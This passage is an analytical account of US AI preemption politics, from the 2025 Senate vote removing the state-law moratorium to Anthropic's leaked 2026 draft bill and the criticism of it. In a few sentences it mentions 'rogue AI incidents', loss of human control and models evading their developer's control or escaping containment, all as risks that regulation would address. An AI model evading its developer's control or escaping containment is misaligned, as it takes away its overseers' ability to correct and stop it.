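By then the Senate was partway through a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. When it reached the moratorium, Cruz introduced the compromise and then withdrew it. According to the Congressional Record, he said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors.

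Cruz then said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The full text of her amendment was "Strike section 40012", which removed the $500 million for AI infrastructure along with the pause.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in roll call 363, shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. The official record lists Blackburn and Cantwell as the sponsors, but Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, also includes the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins among the senators who offered it.

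Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. He had just announced his retirement after criticising the wider bill, and there is little sign that he was defending the moratorium. According to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a commentary written just after the vote, he was voting against every amendment on principle. His no votes on the six previous roll calls are consistent with this.

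### Why so many supporters of the ban voted to remove it

Cruz, who had written the Senate's version of the ban, was among the 99, so not all of them opposed it. Neil Chilson, who had supported the ban, said Republican leaders tried to arrange a 100–0 vote to reunite the party after Blackburn's reversal had thrown it into confusion, and partly to signal that the tally did not reflect the real level of opposition. He called the result "a really close win for opponents".

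Chilson had a motive to make the defeat look narrow, but Cruz's offer of a voice vote supports his account. So does Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Nguyen reads the 52 Republican votes as a show of strength by Trump's populist supporters. That reading fits the evidence less well, because a senator who already knew the ban had lost had no reason to defend it on the record against his own governor.

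Two other factors probably mattered. Trump had privately approved the compromise, and supporters of the ban hoped he would endorse it publicly during the night, which would have given Republicans political cover to support it. Davis had been urging the administration to stay out, and Trump made no statement. The leadership could also hardly risk a dispute over the ban. The White House wanted the bill by 4 July, Greene was threatening to vote against it in the House, and Vice President Vance had to break a tie to pass it in the Senate later that day.

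The vote would have been much closer if it had tested senators' actual support for the ban. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins would have given the Democrats 51 votes, and the other Republicans who had voiced doubts might have raised that to about 54. If Blackburn had kept to the deal and no one else had changed sides, the amendment would have failed on a 50–50 tie. Davis insisted that night that more than three Republicans were ready to defect, so Blackburn's reversal may not have been necessary, but until she reversed, even the ban's opponents expected to lose.

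### Did the op-ed make a difference?

A Senate Commerce Committee page quoted the op-ed alongside nine other statements against the ban, from organisations such as the National Conference of State Legislatures, the Teamsters and Public Citizen. The page criticises "Republicans", so it presumably came from Cantwell's staff and not from Cruz's. Amodei's statement was the only one of the ten from the head of an AI company, which made it useful to opponents who wanted to show that the industry was divided. But the Democrats were almost certain to oppose the ban anyway, and the outcome depended on a few Republicans.

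None of the participants who explained the defeat to Axios, The Markup, The Verge or Transformer credited the op-ed. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists governors, attorneys general, conservative commentators, religious organisations, unions and groups that campaign for consumers and children. Cruz did not name Anthropic among the interests he blamed. Bannon mentioned Amodei afterwards, but as one of the handful of men he did not trust to develop AI without regulation.

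Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence on this point. In her speech before the vote, she argued, much as Amodei had, that Congress had failed to legislate on new technology while the states had acted. But her examples were children and entertainers, and she had been willing to accept a five-year ban while she believed it spared the laws protecting them. Amodei's objection applied almost as strongly to that compromise as to the original proposal, because states that took the money would have been unable to regulate frontier developers, and no federal rule would have filled the gap. If she had been acting on his argument, she would have had no reason to make the deal.

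*AI moratorium stripped from BBB* observes that hardly anyone in the wider debate openly mentioned catastrophic risks. Transformer bet that a moratorium blocking only state laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed.

Albergotti had predicted in May that Anthropic's lobbying "probably won't make much of a difference", mainly because he expected the ban to run into trouble in Congress and the courts anyway. He underestimated the ban, which got past the parliamentarian and came within a vote or so of surviving. In a contest that close, one private conversation with a wavering senator could have mattered, and such lobbying often leaves no public record. But none of the accounts of the defeat names a senator whom Anthropic persuaded.

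## How the op-ed and the vote have been judged since

After the 99–1 vote removed the moratorium from one bill, Republican leaders in Congress tried in late 2025 to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might fail alone. Opponents in both parties objected, and the defence bill became law without preemption.

### New attempts to override state laws

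President Trump also acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not meant for building networks. Cruz had tried to use the same program as leverage.

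An executive order can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this objection within days. To block a state law, the task force would have to win in court.

Its first target was Colorado's AI Act, which Elon Musk's xAI challenged in April 2026. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks after xAI filed it, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts the case as the task force's first victory, but an order that follows an agreed pause is weak evidence of who would have won. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the merits. Governor Polis, who had backed the moratorium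 in 2025, signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements.

In July the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, asking for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

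Trump has also asked Congress for a statute. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that called for a single national standard. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* points out that the framework did not propose complete preemption. States would have kept their traditional powers but lost the power to regulate AI development.

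Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that by June the White House was offering to support three measures in return for preemption: the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses. This dealt with much of Blackburn's objection, since she had abandoned the 2025 compromise over children and performers. It did not deal with Amodei's, because none of the measures sets safety rules for frontier developers.

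The leading bill in the House does set such rules. Representative Obernolte, who had championed the moratorium in the House, wrote it with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft they circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce their general laws. This is close to the trade Amodei suggested in the op-ed.

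Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks even three years is too long for a federal ban on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Amodei had made the same argument against a ten-year ban.

On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave a better example of conflicting state rules than the moratorium's supporters did in 2025. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others limit the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. This is a real difficulty, but the state laws on frontier models would not cause it.

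Trahan changed her position after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November she proposed turning the FRONTIER Act into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. A floor would raise standards in states with weak laws or none, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they wanted.

At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the states' laws remained in force. The Democrats take over in January, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that their bills will still face a president who can veto them and prefers light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

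### Amodei's forecast after eighteen months

Amodei wrote in June 2025 that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, a period that ends in June 2027. The evidence so far mostly supports him. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pointed out that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. In October 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described a summer of "rogue AI incidents" and warnings from AI companies' own employees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027.

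Whether this already counts as fundamental change depends on the standard used. Amodei's own standard is higher. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in June 2026 he still estimated that it was a year or two away. By that standard, his forecast could prove accurate or about a year too early, and either result would do little to support a ten-year ban.

A year after the op-ed, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks could threaten banks and infrastructure. He now wanted regulators to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Outside evaluators would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model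 that failed.

Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important risks. He also conceded that transparency had "felt like all that was possible" politically.

This change of mind strengthens the case against the moratorium, because Amodei found his own proposal inadequate after only a year. It also supports the AI Now Institute's warning about a federal ceiling. If Congress had made a transparency standard the ceiling in 2025, Illinois might not have been able to add outside audits in 2026.

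### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

On 10 June 2026, alongside the essay, Anthropic said Congress should not block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI*, the company specified that the federal law had to be "at least as strong" as its own new framework.

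The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would also limit how much state law a federal law could displace. Preemption would cover only the functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour, and a company that complied with the federal rules would still be liable under state law.

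Anthropic's 2026 conditions were much stricter than those in the 2025 op-ed. They included compulsory testing and a power to block models, whereas a disclosure rule would have been enough a year earlier.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, all of which Anthropic had supported, but not child-safety laws. According to Hashim, it went further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

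The federal power that would have replaced the states' was narrow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department could have acted only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that exceeded SB 53's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

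The department would also have had to persuade a federal court. The judge would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

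Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) criticised the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves without meeting any federal standard. He predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft barred fees that depended on the result, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator. The Commerce Department could not have tightened the rules later, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

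Hashim concluded in Transformer that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. But he credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which is only partly true. Amodei's June essay had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so a role for the courts was not new. But he had also written that the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators, and the draft left this out. It also left out the comparison with aircraft, whose makers have to show that a design is safe before anyone flies it. Under the draft, the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous.

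### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic soon promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, defended the general approach. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

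Cimino said that Anthropic had wanted narrow preemption since 2024, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He compared this with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The new wording would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also constrain regulation. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, replied that the draft fell far short of a very strong standard and so did not meet Anthropic's condition.

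They also disagreed about how quickly the government should be able to stop a model. Cimino wanted courts to act fast in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but with safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz pointed out that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government needed at least that much power over frontier AI, with the model kept offline during the legal dispute. His version would keep court review but move it to after the shutdown, which seems better suited to a danger that is by definition imminent.

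Cimino said the threshold for the size of the risk came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. But that law, SB 53, uses the threshold to define the risks a company must assess and describe. The draft used it to decide when the government could intervene, and added that the risk must be imminent. The threshold may be far too high for an emergency power, even if it is reasonable for paperwork.

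Amodei gave his own account in early December, in a long post on X answering a critic of Anthropic's record. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng (凤凰网), includes a Chinese translation of the whole post. He took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something that looked like a complete bill and that the text's preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to get a law passed, though in 2024 he had spent weeks working through the text of SB 1047.

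This makes a deliberate retreat less likely, but it is a weak defence of the company. The congressional offices had asked for the draft to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as law, and they could not have known that the company's chief executive had not read it. Mowshowitz had already objected that even a preliminary draft can become a template.

In the same post, Amodei said that federal law should serve mainly as a floor. He also promised to support the five measures from an essay he had published on 30 November:

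- risk assessments inside each company
- compulsory testing and audits
- outside evaluators with much the same access as employees
- waiting periods to slow down AI systems that help build their successors
- limits on the pace of development when a model fails on safety

Those proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

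The word "mainly" leaves some room for a federal ceiling. Cimino had said in October that common federal standards made sense for incident reports and the publication of test results, so a ceiling may apply to these. Amodei's op-ed had left open the choice between a floor and a ceiling. Eighteen months later he had mostly settled on a floor, which lets states set stricter rules.

Amodei insists that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it says in public, but his own admission about the preemption clause contradicts this, at least for the October draft. Anthropic held throughout that Congress should not override state laws without putting a federal law in their place, and even the draft met that condition. But the company changed its view of how strong the federal law had to be, and the draft fell well below the standard it had set four months earlier.

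### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve the industry instead of the public, but they disagree about whether it wanted strict rules or weak ones. Reason suspected in 2025 that Amodei wanted rules that would burden his competitors, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic was using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Hashim and Mowshowitz think the company wanted weak rules to protect itself. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone.

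The draft bill is hard to reconcile with the first version, because a company trying to burden its rivals would hardly let them choose evaluators who certify themselves. It fits the second version better, though Anthropic also had a more specific reason to fear the government. Mowshowitz himself describes the government's earlier action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model as ad hoc and damaging, and Hashim says that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company. A company can accept strict rules and still reasonably want a judge to review such decisions.

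Anthropic's record in state politics is some evidence against the view that it only wants to avoid regulation. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, more often than Illinois requires. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies, and Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53.

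In his December post, Amodei accepted that capture happens in some industries but said critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes little sense. He attributed some of his disagreements with safety advocates to Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models. He argued that an agency that can block models at will may become lax because nobody makes it justify its decisions, while one that must convince a court has to be rigorous. The argument is plausible, but he gave no example, and it does not explain why the draft required the judge to weigh only the harm of blocking a model.

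The post also describes Anthropic's work in 2025, which Amodei called mainly defensive, according to 凤凰网's translation: stopping the worst attempts at preemption, funding opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation, and helping some state laws to pass. He said most of this work happened in private, with many similar efforts for every op-ed he wrote. This fits Semafor's report in May 2025 that Anthropic was already lobbying members of Congress against the moratorium. But Amodei does not name any member whose vote the company changed.
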